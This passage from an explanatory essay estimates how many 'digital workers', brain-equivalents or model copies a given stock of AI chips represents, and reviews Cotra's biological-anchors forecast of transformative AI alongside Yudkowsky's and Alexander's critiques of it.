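> 19 trillion ÷ (0.8 to 8 million) = 2.4 to 24 million workers

The final median of 7 million is close to the middle of the second range, so the timed tasks seem to have determined it, while thinking speed mostly raised the top of the interval.

### Sixty times as many workers as brains

The brain method gives a far smaller count for the same chips:

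> 10^25 operations a day ÷ 86,400 seconds = 1.16 × 10^20 operations per second
>
> 1.16 × 10^20 ÷ 10^15 = about 116,000 brains
>
> 7 million workers ÷ 116,000 brains = 60

Epoch AI rounds the number of brains to 100,000, which makes the ratio 70. Its article gives a ratio of about 500, which doesn't match either figure. A ratio of 500 would fit an estimate of about 50 million workers, and the article's abstract mentions tens of millions, so the 500 may be left over from an earlier version.

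Working hours explain a factor of three, because a brain-equivalent runs day and night while a digital worker represents one eight-hour shift a day. The remaining factor of 20 comes from how many operations each method counts per hour of work. At the central figure, a brain performs 3.6 × 10^18 operations in an hour. For an hour of work, GPT-5 wrote 100,000 to 1 million tokens at 100 to 600 billion operations each. That is a total of 10^16 to 6 × 10^17 operations, or 6 to 360 times fewer than the brain.

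At the low figure of 10^13 operations per second for a brain, the same chips come to 12 million brains, and the gap nearly closes. The comparison is decent evidence that some office work needs much less than the central figure of 10^15. It doesn't show that the central figure is too high, because it is weak evidence about the computing needed to match a whole person. GPT-5 was doing a narrow selection of what a programmer's brain can do, while the programmer's brain was also seeing, moving and remembering.

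### How many tokens make a working day

The choice of divisor affects the result more than anything else in the calculation. People type, read and think at different speeds, and AI agents process text differently from people. Milkweed's *Compute as People* cites a measurement from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks. In an eight-hour run, agents wrote about 499,000 tokens but read about 29 million, because an agent rereads its instructions, files and earlier steps each time it acts. The run cost about $123, while the human experts cost about $1,855 each.

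More recent evidence also suggests heavy token use. SemiAnalysis published examples of analysts' work done with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 in 2026, such as building financial models and charts. By one rough estimate, eight hours of this work took 7 to 30 million tokens.

The table divides the same 19 trillion tokens a day by each of these figures.

| Basis for one person's day | Tokens in eight hours | Workers |
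|---|---|---|
| Typing, 52 words a minute | 33,000 | 570 million |
| Inner monologue, 100 tokens a minute | 48,000 | 400 million |
| Reading, 238 words a minute | 150,000 | 125 million |
| Thinking, 380 words a minute | 240,000 | 80 million |
| RE-Bench agents, text written | 499,000 | 38 million |
| GPT-5 on METR's timed tasks | 0.8 to 8 million | 2.4 to 24 million |
| Claude Opus 4.7 on analysts' work | 7 to 30 million | 0.6 to 2.7 million |
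| RE-Bench agents, text read and written | 29.5 million | 0.6 million |

The last two rows are too low because they count everything an agent reads toward each worker's usage, while the 19 trillion covers mainly what GPT-5 wrote. Reading a text also takes less chip time than writing it, since a chip can process a long text all at once and an operator can store the results for the next step. A consistent count would need OpenAI's total for text read, with text whose results were already stored counted separately.

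Milkweed works from prices rather than tokens. At the prices developers charged, tasks that would take people 13 hours cost about $80, or $6 per hour of human work replaced. That was half the hourly price of an H100 on Amazon's cloud, so Milkweed concluded that an H100 can do an hour of expert work in half an hour. The 4 million H100e that Nvidia had installed by the end of 2024 would then do the work of 8 million people, under 1 per cent of the world's billion or so knowledge workers.

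Those 8 million work around the clock, so they are equivalent to 24 million people on eight-hour shifts, or 6 per H100e. Epoch AI's median works out at about 15 per H100e. The two estimates agree fairly well, but Milkweed's figure depends on an expensive chip. At $2 an hour, $6 pays for three hours of an H100, and each chip replaces one worker. The true number of workers per chip is probably higher, because the $6 also covers the developer's profit and other costs.

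### Copies, and how fast they run

Other forecasters count copies of a model instead of workers. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, assumed that OpenAI could run GPT-4 on the chips that had trained it:

> 3 × 10^25 operations ÷ 115 days = 3 × 10^18 operations per second
>
> 3 × 10^18 ÷ 10^12 operations per token = 3 million tokens per second
>
> 3 million ÷ 10 tokens per second for each copy = 300,000 copies

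The brain method would count the same chips as 3,000 brains, a hundredth as many. Davidson expected the next model to have ten times the parameters and ten times the training data. Training it would take a hundred times as much computing but running it only ten times as much, so the training chips could run ten times as many copies, or 3 million. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, assumed instead that the computing per token would stay the same, so the chips could run a hundred times as many copies. GPT-5 fits that assumption better, since Epoch AI's guess of 100 to 600 billion operations per token is lower than the trillion Davidson had allowed for GPT-4.

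AI 2027 forecasts that its leading company will run 300,000 AI research agents at 230 tokens a second each in the first quarter of 2027, and 600,000 at 430 tokens a second each by the last quarter. The forecast assumes that a person thinks at 10 words a second, which puts the agents at 17 times human speed in the first quarter and 32 times in the last. The forecast's summary instead gives a million agents at 50 times human speed for the end of 2027, which is about 2.6 times as much text in total.

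A company can trade one for the other. AI 2027 works through the case of a model with 10 trillion parameters on 1,000 specialised inference chips, which together have the arithmetic of 100,000 H100s:

| | Copies | Tokens per second, each | Tokens per second, total |
|---|---|---|---|
| As many copies as fit in memory | 440,000 | 45 | 20 million |
| Very fast copies | 1,000 | 1,350 | 1.35 million |

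Making each copy of the model 30 times faster cuts total output by 93 per cent, because each reading of the model's weights is then shared among ten users instead of hundreds. But the fast copies could finish a long proof or a tricky piece of debugging in a day, while the slow ones would need a month. No single figure for "workers" captures both total output and speed, and Epoch AI admits that its own figure leaves speed out.

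More copies also help less if the work is hard to divide. In a July 2026 report in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, Phil Trammell argues that the difficulty of splitting up work, coordinating it and combining the results may hold back even millions of virtual researchers.

### Cheaper work on the same chips

A fleet's brain count depends only on its chips and how heavily they are used, but its worker count also rises when models need less computing to do the same job. Epoch AI found that the cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of maths, science and games of skill had fallen by about 47 per cent a quarter since 2023, or about 13-fold a year.

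If all of that came from models needing less computing, the 480,000 H100e that could run 7 million GPT-5-level workers in October 2025 could run about 90 million a year later. But some of it came from cheaper chips. Epoch AI estimates that AI hardware's performance per dollar rises 49 per cent a year, and removing that leaves a ninefold gain, or about 60 million workers. Thinner profit margins may account for some of the rest. On the central figure, the chips still equal 116,000 brains, so there would be about 500 workers per brain, the ratio Epoch AI's article gave a year too early.

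The rate is uncertain and depends on the task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower range of 5- to 10-fold a year. It also cites earlier work in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one collection of maths problems and 3.2-fold on another.

All these rates assume a fixed standard of work, but employers tend to want the best model. At $10 per million tokens, GPT-5 would have cost $8 to $80 for eight hours of METR's tasks. The Claude Opus 4.7 examples come to roughly $7 to $30 a day, at an average of about $1 per million tokens. The jobs differ too much for a firm comparison, but the cost of a day's work does not appear to have fallen anywhere near 13-fold. Newer models have cheaper tokens but use more of them on harder work.

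Milkweed's forecast has the same problem. It assumes that inference keeps getting at least ten times cheaper each year, which would let the world's chips replace 1 per cent of knowledge workers in 2025, 10 per cent in 2026 and all of them in 2027. The evidence for that rate is the price of GPT-4-style output, which fell from about $40 to $0.10 per million tokens in under two years, but most knowledge work needs a better model than GPT-4.

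In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the memory shipped with AI chips through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million frontier-model agents at once, or billions using efficient open models. The top of the frontier range exceeds the American workforce. The range also includes the brain count for 100 million H100e, which would be 59 million brains. This may be a coincidence, because an agent that fits in memory could be doing anything from an hour's work in a minute to nothing of value.

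### What a digital worker can't do

Epoch AI says that OpenAI could not do the jobs of 7 million people, because the estimate counts workers only on tasks that GPT-5 can complete, and most jobs also include tasks it can't. Suppose AI instantly finishes 90 per cent of a job, and a person still has to do the remaining tenth. The job then gets done ten times faster, whether there are 7 million digital workers or 7. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* builds this limit into its model of AI research by dividing the work into tasks that AI can do and tasks that only people can do.

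Redwood Research, which compared the costs of AI and human work on tasks of different lengths, warns that models may succeed mainly on the less expensive tasks at each length. The estimated tokens per hour of work would then be too low, and the estimated number of workers too high. Ignoring failed attempts would have the same effect. If a model succeeds half the time, each finished task takes on average twice as many tokens as a single attempt, plus someone's time to identify the failures.

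The estimate also assumes that one token of GPT-5's output is worth one token of human thought. Epoch AI gives translation as a counter-example, because GPT-5 writes out the answer in far fewer tokens than a person would use thinking about it. On other jobs, the model writes out long reasoning that an experienced worker would skip. People may not think in words at all, in which case the figure of 380 a minute measures the wrong thing. The timed tasks are much less open to this objection because they compare finished work, but they cover only software.

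Though rough, the estimate is still useful for a comparison with human staff. Epoch AI guessed that the leading AI companies had about 10,000 employees in total, not all of them researchers. Even the low end of its interval, 400,000 digital workers, is 40 times that many. If the models could do AI research well, laboratories would not be short of copies.

### AI researchers or experiments

The same method gives about 12.7 million digital workers for the 870,000 H100e that OpenAI had for research at the end of 2025. Running that many would use all of those chips and leave none for training test models. People who predict an explosion of AI research often overlook this tradeoff. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* objects to the common assumption that a company will train a digital researcher on a large cluster and then use it to run millions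 of copies. A company trying to improve its models would want that cluster to train the next one.

Experiments use far more computing than the researchers who design them. If a third of Anthropic's staff did research in mid-2026, each researcher had about 630 H100e. Suppose AI researchers needed as much:

> 870,000 H100e ÷ 630 = about 1,400 researchers
>
> chips to run them = 1,400 ÷ 15 workers per H100e = about 95

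Fewer than a hundred chips would run the models, and the rest would run the experiments. Cutting the computing needed to run the models by a factor of 13 would free about 87 chips, enough for a seventh of one researcher's experiments. On this assumption, the enormous count of digital workers is almost useless for estimating how fast a laboratory's research could go.

AI 2027 forecasts something between the two extremes. By late 2027 its leading company uses 6 per cent of its computing to run AI researchers and 35 per cent for their experiments. It doesn't raise the 6 per cent, because research labour would already be abundant and more of it would take chips from experiments. The 600,000 copies would share about 5 million H100e for experiments, or 9 each. At 32 times human speed, that is 0.3 H100e for every human-speed researcher, a two-thousandth of what each of Anthropic's people may have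 now. The forecast therefore depends on AI researchers being extremely good at choosing what to test.

It is an open question whether careful thought can replace experiments to that extent. A better researcher might drop bad ideas before testing them, design each test to answer more questions, or learn from a small model what a large one will do. If a test at a thousandth of full size gave a reliable result, a laboratory could run a thousand of them with the computing needed for one full-size test. Sceptics reply that ideas eventually have to be tested in experiments that need a lot of computing.

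Whitfill and Wu's attempt to measure this gave opposite answers, an elasticity of substitution of 2.58 for raw computing and about zero for large experiments. A simple case shows how much is at stake. Give researchers and computing equal weight in the standard formula, in which σ is the elasticity:

> research effort = (½ × computing^s + ½ × researchers^s)^(1/s), where s = 1 − 1/σ

Then multiply the researchers by 100 and leave the computing for experiments as it was:

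| Elasticity (σ) | Increase in research effort |
|---|---|
| 2.58 | 35 times |
| 1 | 10 times |
| 0.89 | 7 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0 | None |

The third row is there because of a check in the paper's appendix. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing differently, the estimate for raw computing fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1. In their model, an elasticity below 1 rules out a runaway acceleration from software alone unless new ideas get easier to find as the field advances, which they think implausible. The finding that favours AI researchers is therefore weaker than the headline figure suggests. The estimate for large experiments stayed near or below zero in every ordinary check, though it uses the paper's weakest data.

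Both have since joined a larger group that calls the results inconclusive. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) instead ask how much each improvement in AI speeds up the research that leads to the next. They measure improvement on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities, where one point separates Claude Opus 4.8 from Opus 4.7. They calculate that each point must raise research productivity by about 15 per cent for progress to keep accelerating without more chips or people.

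Staff at Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude made them about four times as productive. The models had gained 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was unclear:

> 4^(1/16) = 1.09, or 9 per cent per point

That is less than 15 per cent, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is an overestimate. They also expect the gain per point to be rising. The 15 per cent threshold is very rough, since it assumes that the efficiency of AI software and total research effort both tripled each year.

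Laboratories are already moving chips towards AI labour. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing spent on running coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must have started below 1 per cent, but OpenAI didn't give the final figure. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on what any laboratory spends on running AI for research, so outsiders can't tell whether the split is closer to AI 2027's 6 to 35 or the 95 chips in 870,000 above.

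A laboratory could find out more by randomly giving some teams extra AI labour and others extra computing for experiments, then comparing what they achieve. Cunningham and colleagues suggest this experiment and a cheaper survey, which would ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both.

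## Cotra's biological anchors: forecasting with the brain figure

Forecasters have also used the brain figure to predict when AI will match people. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020), who like Carlsmith was writing for Open Philanthropy, started from his 10^15 operations per second and asked when somebody could afford to train "transformative AI" (TAI), meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The report gave a 10 per cent chance of TAI by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100. The blogger Scott Alexander wrote in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) that by early 2026 most forecasts ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s, and that 2052 looked far too late.

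### Running a brain and training one

Cotra assumed that a transformative model working at human speed would perform about 10^16 operations per second, ten times the brain figure, because human designs tend to be less efficient than nature's. Seventeen H100s at 30 per cent utilisation could run such a model if it existed. Training it would take far more computing, because it would have to learn from an enormous number of examples.

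The simplest of Cotra's six "anchors" for the cost of training is a human lifetime. If a person takes about 32 years to reach peak productivity:

> 10^15 operations per second × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 operations

Cotra multiplied this by about 1,000, partly because neural networks learn much more slowly than people. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, about 100 lifetimes of reading. Evolution may also give babies some knowledge at birth, such as a rough sense of how objects behave. Cotra still gave this anchor a weight of only 5 per cent, because companies could already nearly afford a training run of that size and had not produced anything transformative.

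Three other anchors, with 65 per cent of the weight between them, start from the size of the network. A larger network costs more to run and also needs more examples, so the brain figure affects the total twice:

> training operations = operations per second × seconds per example × number of examples

The seconds per example are the model's "horizon", or how long it has to act before it can learn whether it did well. Predicting the next word takes about a second, while running a company might take years. Cotra considered short, medium and long horizons, centred on 32 seconds, 8.8 hours and about a year. For a model with 3 × 10^14 parameters, the report's rule of 1,700 × parameters^0.8 gives 6.5 × 10^14 examples. At the medium horizon:

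> 10^16 × 32,000 seconds × 6.5 × 10^14 = 2 × 10^35 operations

Cotra combined probability distributions rather than central values, and got a median of 3 × 10^34. The table shows how long Colossus 2 would take to perform each anchor's median amount of computation, assuming 2020 algorithms and 30 per cent utilisation.

| Anchor | Operations to train | Weight | Time on Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
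| Human lifetime | 10^28 | 5 per cent | 4 months |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^31 | 20 per cent | 360 years |
| Genome (one parameter per byte of human DNA) | 3 × 10^33 | 10 per cent | 110,000 years |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30 per cent | 1.1 million years |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^38 | 15 per cent | 3.6 billion years |
| Evolution (all animal brains since the first neurons) | 10^41 | 10 per cent | 3.6 trillion years |

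The lifetime figure is 10^28 rather than 10^27 because Cotra ruled out amounts of computing that companies had already tried. The remaining 10 per cent of the weight covers the chance that training needs more computing than any of the anchors suggest.

Colossus 2 has enough computing power to run 88,000 models of the size Cotra had in mind, but it would need over a million years to train one under her medium-horizon anchor. Moravec's forecast left out the computation needed for training.

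### From operations to a year

Cotra then asked when somebody could pay for the training. In 2020 a dollar bought about 10^17 operations, so the medium-horizon anchor would have cost $300 quadrillion. The report assumed that the price of computing would halve every 2.5 years, and that better algorithms would halve the operations needed every two to three years. By 2045, after ten halvings of each:

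> operations needed = 3 × 10^34 ÷ 1,024 = 3 × 10^31
>
> operations per dollar = 10^17 × 1,024 = 10^20
>
> cost = about $300 billion

Cotra expected spending on the largest training run to reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to about 1 per cent of national income. For the United States that limit would be roughly $400 billion in 2045, enough to pay for the run. The overall median was later, at 2052, because Cotra put more than a third of the weight on the two anchors that require the most computation and on the chance that none of the anchors is enough.

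Dividing by the growth rate makes very uncertain inputs look less important. The anchors span 13 powers of ten, but if the computing available for training, adjusted for better algorithms, grew by a factor of 3.6 each year, it would cross that range in 23 years. The forecast date therefore depends at least as much on the growth rates as on any estimate about brains.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the risks of AI, attacked the method in December 2021. He argued that the brain's computing power doesn't constrain how much a different algorithm would need. In an analogy that Alexander quotes in *Biological Anchors* (2022), he pointed out that the brain runs on 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. That prediction would be an obvious mistake because people know how differently brains and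 chips use energy. They also use computation differently, and Yudkowsky thought people took the computing comparison seriously only because they knew so little about either side of it.

He also objected to treating better algorithms as a steady reduction in the cost of one method. He expected that by 2040 researchers would have found another method that used computing differently, rather than training brain-sized networks by today's method at a lower price. He therefore thought the report's dates were too late, because researchers look for the cheapest method and knowledge accumulates.

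A new method could instead need more computing, as deep learning did compared with what Moravec had imagined. Yudkowsky accepted this possibility but thought it less likely. He expected future methods to learn less like evolution, which works by blind trial and error, and more like a child, who learns a lot from each experience.

The history of chess programs gives each side some support. Paul Christiano, who had advised Cotra, reported that a modern program could have won the 1995 computer championship with about a fiftieth of the winner's computing. Modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning by well over a thousandfold. By this measure, hardware mattered more than algorithms, which supports forecasting from hardware. But no realistic amount of computing would bring the 1995 program up to modern standards, so how much algorithms contributed depends on which year's performance one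 tries to match.

Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, offered a more modest defence in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still found the method useful for setting limits on the date. The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy spelled out one version of this argument. If evolution found the best algorithm, AI will match the brain when it has the same computing, and if evolution found a poor one, sooner. The brain's computing is then an upper limit on what AI needs, which largely answers the point about 20 watts. However, the argument assumes that researchers will find an algorithm as good as evolution's soon after they have the hardware for it.

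A rough ceiling is better than no estimate if people treat it as a rough ceiling. Cotra's report made it easy to treat it as a forecast instead, because the report gave each anchor a weight and produced a median year.

### What Alexander found in 2026

Alexander's retrospective compares the report's growth rates with what happened. It uses effective compute, which Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy defines as a combination of computing and the quality of algorithms. If a company doubles its hardware and halves the number of operations its algorithms need for the same result, its effective compute rises fourfold.

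| Growth per year | Expected | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Computing used in the largest training runs | About 2.8 times | 3.6 times |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Effective compute | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

The 2.8 is the expected total divided by the expected gain from algorithms. Over five years, growth of 3.6 times a year multiplies effective compute by about 600, and growth of 10.7 times a year multiplies it by 140,000.

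Cotra's forecasts of hardware prices and spending were close, so she more or less foresaw the boom in data centres. She left out one source of growth, longer training runs. Most of the error came from her forecast of algorithmic progress. Her main source was a study of image classifiers by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. It found that matching the accuracy of AlexNet, a classifier from 2012, took 44 times less computing seven years later, a gain of about 1.7 times a year. Cotra assumed slower progress because researchers find it easier to improve on a narrow test than on general ability.

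Later research suggested otherwise. Alexander reports that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already made the simple gains. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 post, lists three estimates of annual improvement for language models, from slightly under 3-fold to 4-fold. Cotra had warned that she had researched algorithmic progress less than any other part of the model.

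Alexander's 2022 experiment shows how easily a test of the model could miss the problem. He changed the weights, the spending limit and several growth rates at once, and the median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. But the fastest algorithmic progress he tried halved the computing required every 18 months, an improvement of about 1.6 times a year.

A simplified calculation shows how much the growth rate matters. GPT-3 took about 10^23 operations to train in 2020, so reaching the medium-horizon anchor required 3 × 10^11 times as much effective compute:

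> at 3.6 times a year: log(3 × 10^11) ÷ log(3.6) = 21 years, or 2041
>
> at 10.7 times a year: log(3 × 10^11) ÷ log(10.7) = 11 years, or 2031

Correcting the growth rate therefore moves this anchor's date a decade earlier, with the same brain figure. The second date is based on growth continuing at its recent rate until then.

Alexander relies on a similar result for Davidson's model, which extends Cotra's by letting AI speed up its own development. John Crox updated Davidson's model in 2025 with Epoch AI's growth figures, and its date for AI that can do all human work moved to about 2030. Alexander concludes that Cotra's approach was sound and that one badly estimated input made the forecast wrong.

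Faster growth accounts for only part of that shift. The version Crox started from gave 2040, and the new growth figures alone moved the estimate to late 2034. Crox also cut the effective compute needed for full automation from 10^36 operations, a figure inspired by biology, to 2 × 10^32. The lower figure was based on a judgement that the AI systems of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5 per cent of AI research tasks, combined with Davidson's estimate of how much more computing it takes to go from automating a few per cent of tasks to automating all of them. With both changes, the central estimate was late 2028, and the average across several scenarios was 2030.

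### Did Yudkowsky win the argument?

Alexander credits Yudkowsky for expecting AI sooner than Cotra did, but not for his reason, which was that a new method would overturn the forecast. Alexander thinks no method has done that yet. The closest candidate is the "reasoning" models that appeared in 2024, which improve their answers by generating more text before replying, but Alexander thinks this change was too small to matter on a scale of many powers of ten.

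One published reply argues that he concedes too little. It counts reasoning models as exactly the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind, because they let developers improve results without the usual increase in training. Each earlier GPT model used about a hundred times as much training computing as the one before, while GPT-5 probably used at most ten times as much as GPT-4. A commenter answered that the gain was worth perhaps two years of progress but couldn't continue for long, because generating ever more text soon costs more than hiring a person. Neither side had a measurement that would settle how large a change must be to count as a new method.

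The reply's stronger argument is that multiplying rough guesses can work well when each is nearly right, but fails when one has no connection to reality. If five guesses are each wrong by a factor of two, in random directions, the product is typically wrong by a factor of less than five. Averaging several guesses that have no connection to reality doesn't help. The reply's main example is the evolution anchor, most of which comes from the nervous systems of tiny worms called nematodes. Alexander had pointed out that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel, so removing them barely changes the date. The reply compares this to an economist whose forecast includes both the end of the world and a gift of alien technology. Even if the two cancel, a reader should still question the rest of the forecast.

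That is a good reason to distrust the weights, but the actual error came from an ordinary measurement of image classifiers. The argument about factors of two also leaves out growth rates, whose errors compound. Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress was too low by a factor of 2.3 a year, which becomes a factor of more than 60 after five years.

Crox's update supports the reply more than Alexander allows, since the 2030 date depends partly on discarding the biological requirement. But the simplified calculation gives 2031 with Cotra's favourite anchor unchanged. The agreement might mean the anchor was about right or, as Alexander admits, might be luck.

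### Why the forecast didn't test the brain figure

Even if everyone agreed that transformative AI had arrived, its arrival date would be very weak evidence about the brain figure. In Cotra's formula, a tenfold change in the brain figure changes the training total by a factor of about 63, or 10^1.8. At the actual growth rate of effective compute, that moves the forecast date by less than two years. Using 10^13 or 10^17 instead of 10^15 would move it about three and a half years earlier or later, respectively. Errors in the horizon, the number of examples or the growth rate could easily hide a difference of that size.

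The lifetime anchor uses the brain figure most directly, and training runs have already passed its median after adjusting for better algorithms. At the midpoints of Epoch AI's estimates for the number of chips and days, GPT-4.5 took roughly 3 × 10^26 operations to train. If algorithms improved threefold a year for four years, that equals about 2 × 10^28 operations with the algorithms of 2020, twice the anchor's median. GPT-4.5 did not transform the economy, but this doesn't show that the brain figure of 10^15 is too low, because the anchor gave a wide range around its median and its factor of 1,000 for slower learning was a guess.

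There is also no clear test of the horizons. Alexander considers the short horizon ruled out, because AI can already do tasks that take people hours and hasn't yet become transformative. However, the length of task a model can complete differs from the length of experience it needs for each training example. Cotra had suggested that skills a model learns on a short horizon might carry over to longer tasks.

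The amount of computation needed to run current models tests Cotra's assumption about model size more directly. For an hour's worth of software work, GPT-5 used 6 to 360 times fewer operations than the central brain figure implies, and so 60 to 3,600 times fewer than the model in Cotra's forecast would use. If models that need this little computation prove transformative, Cotra assumed far too large a model. Carlsmith's figure could still be right, since he never meant it as a minimum.
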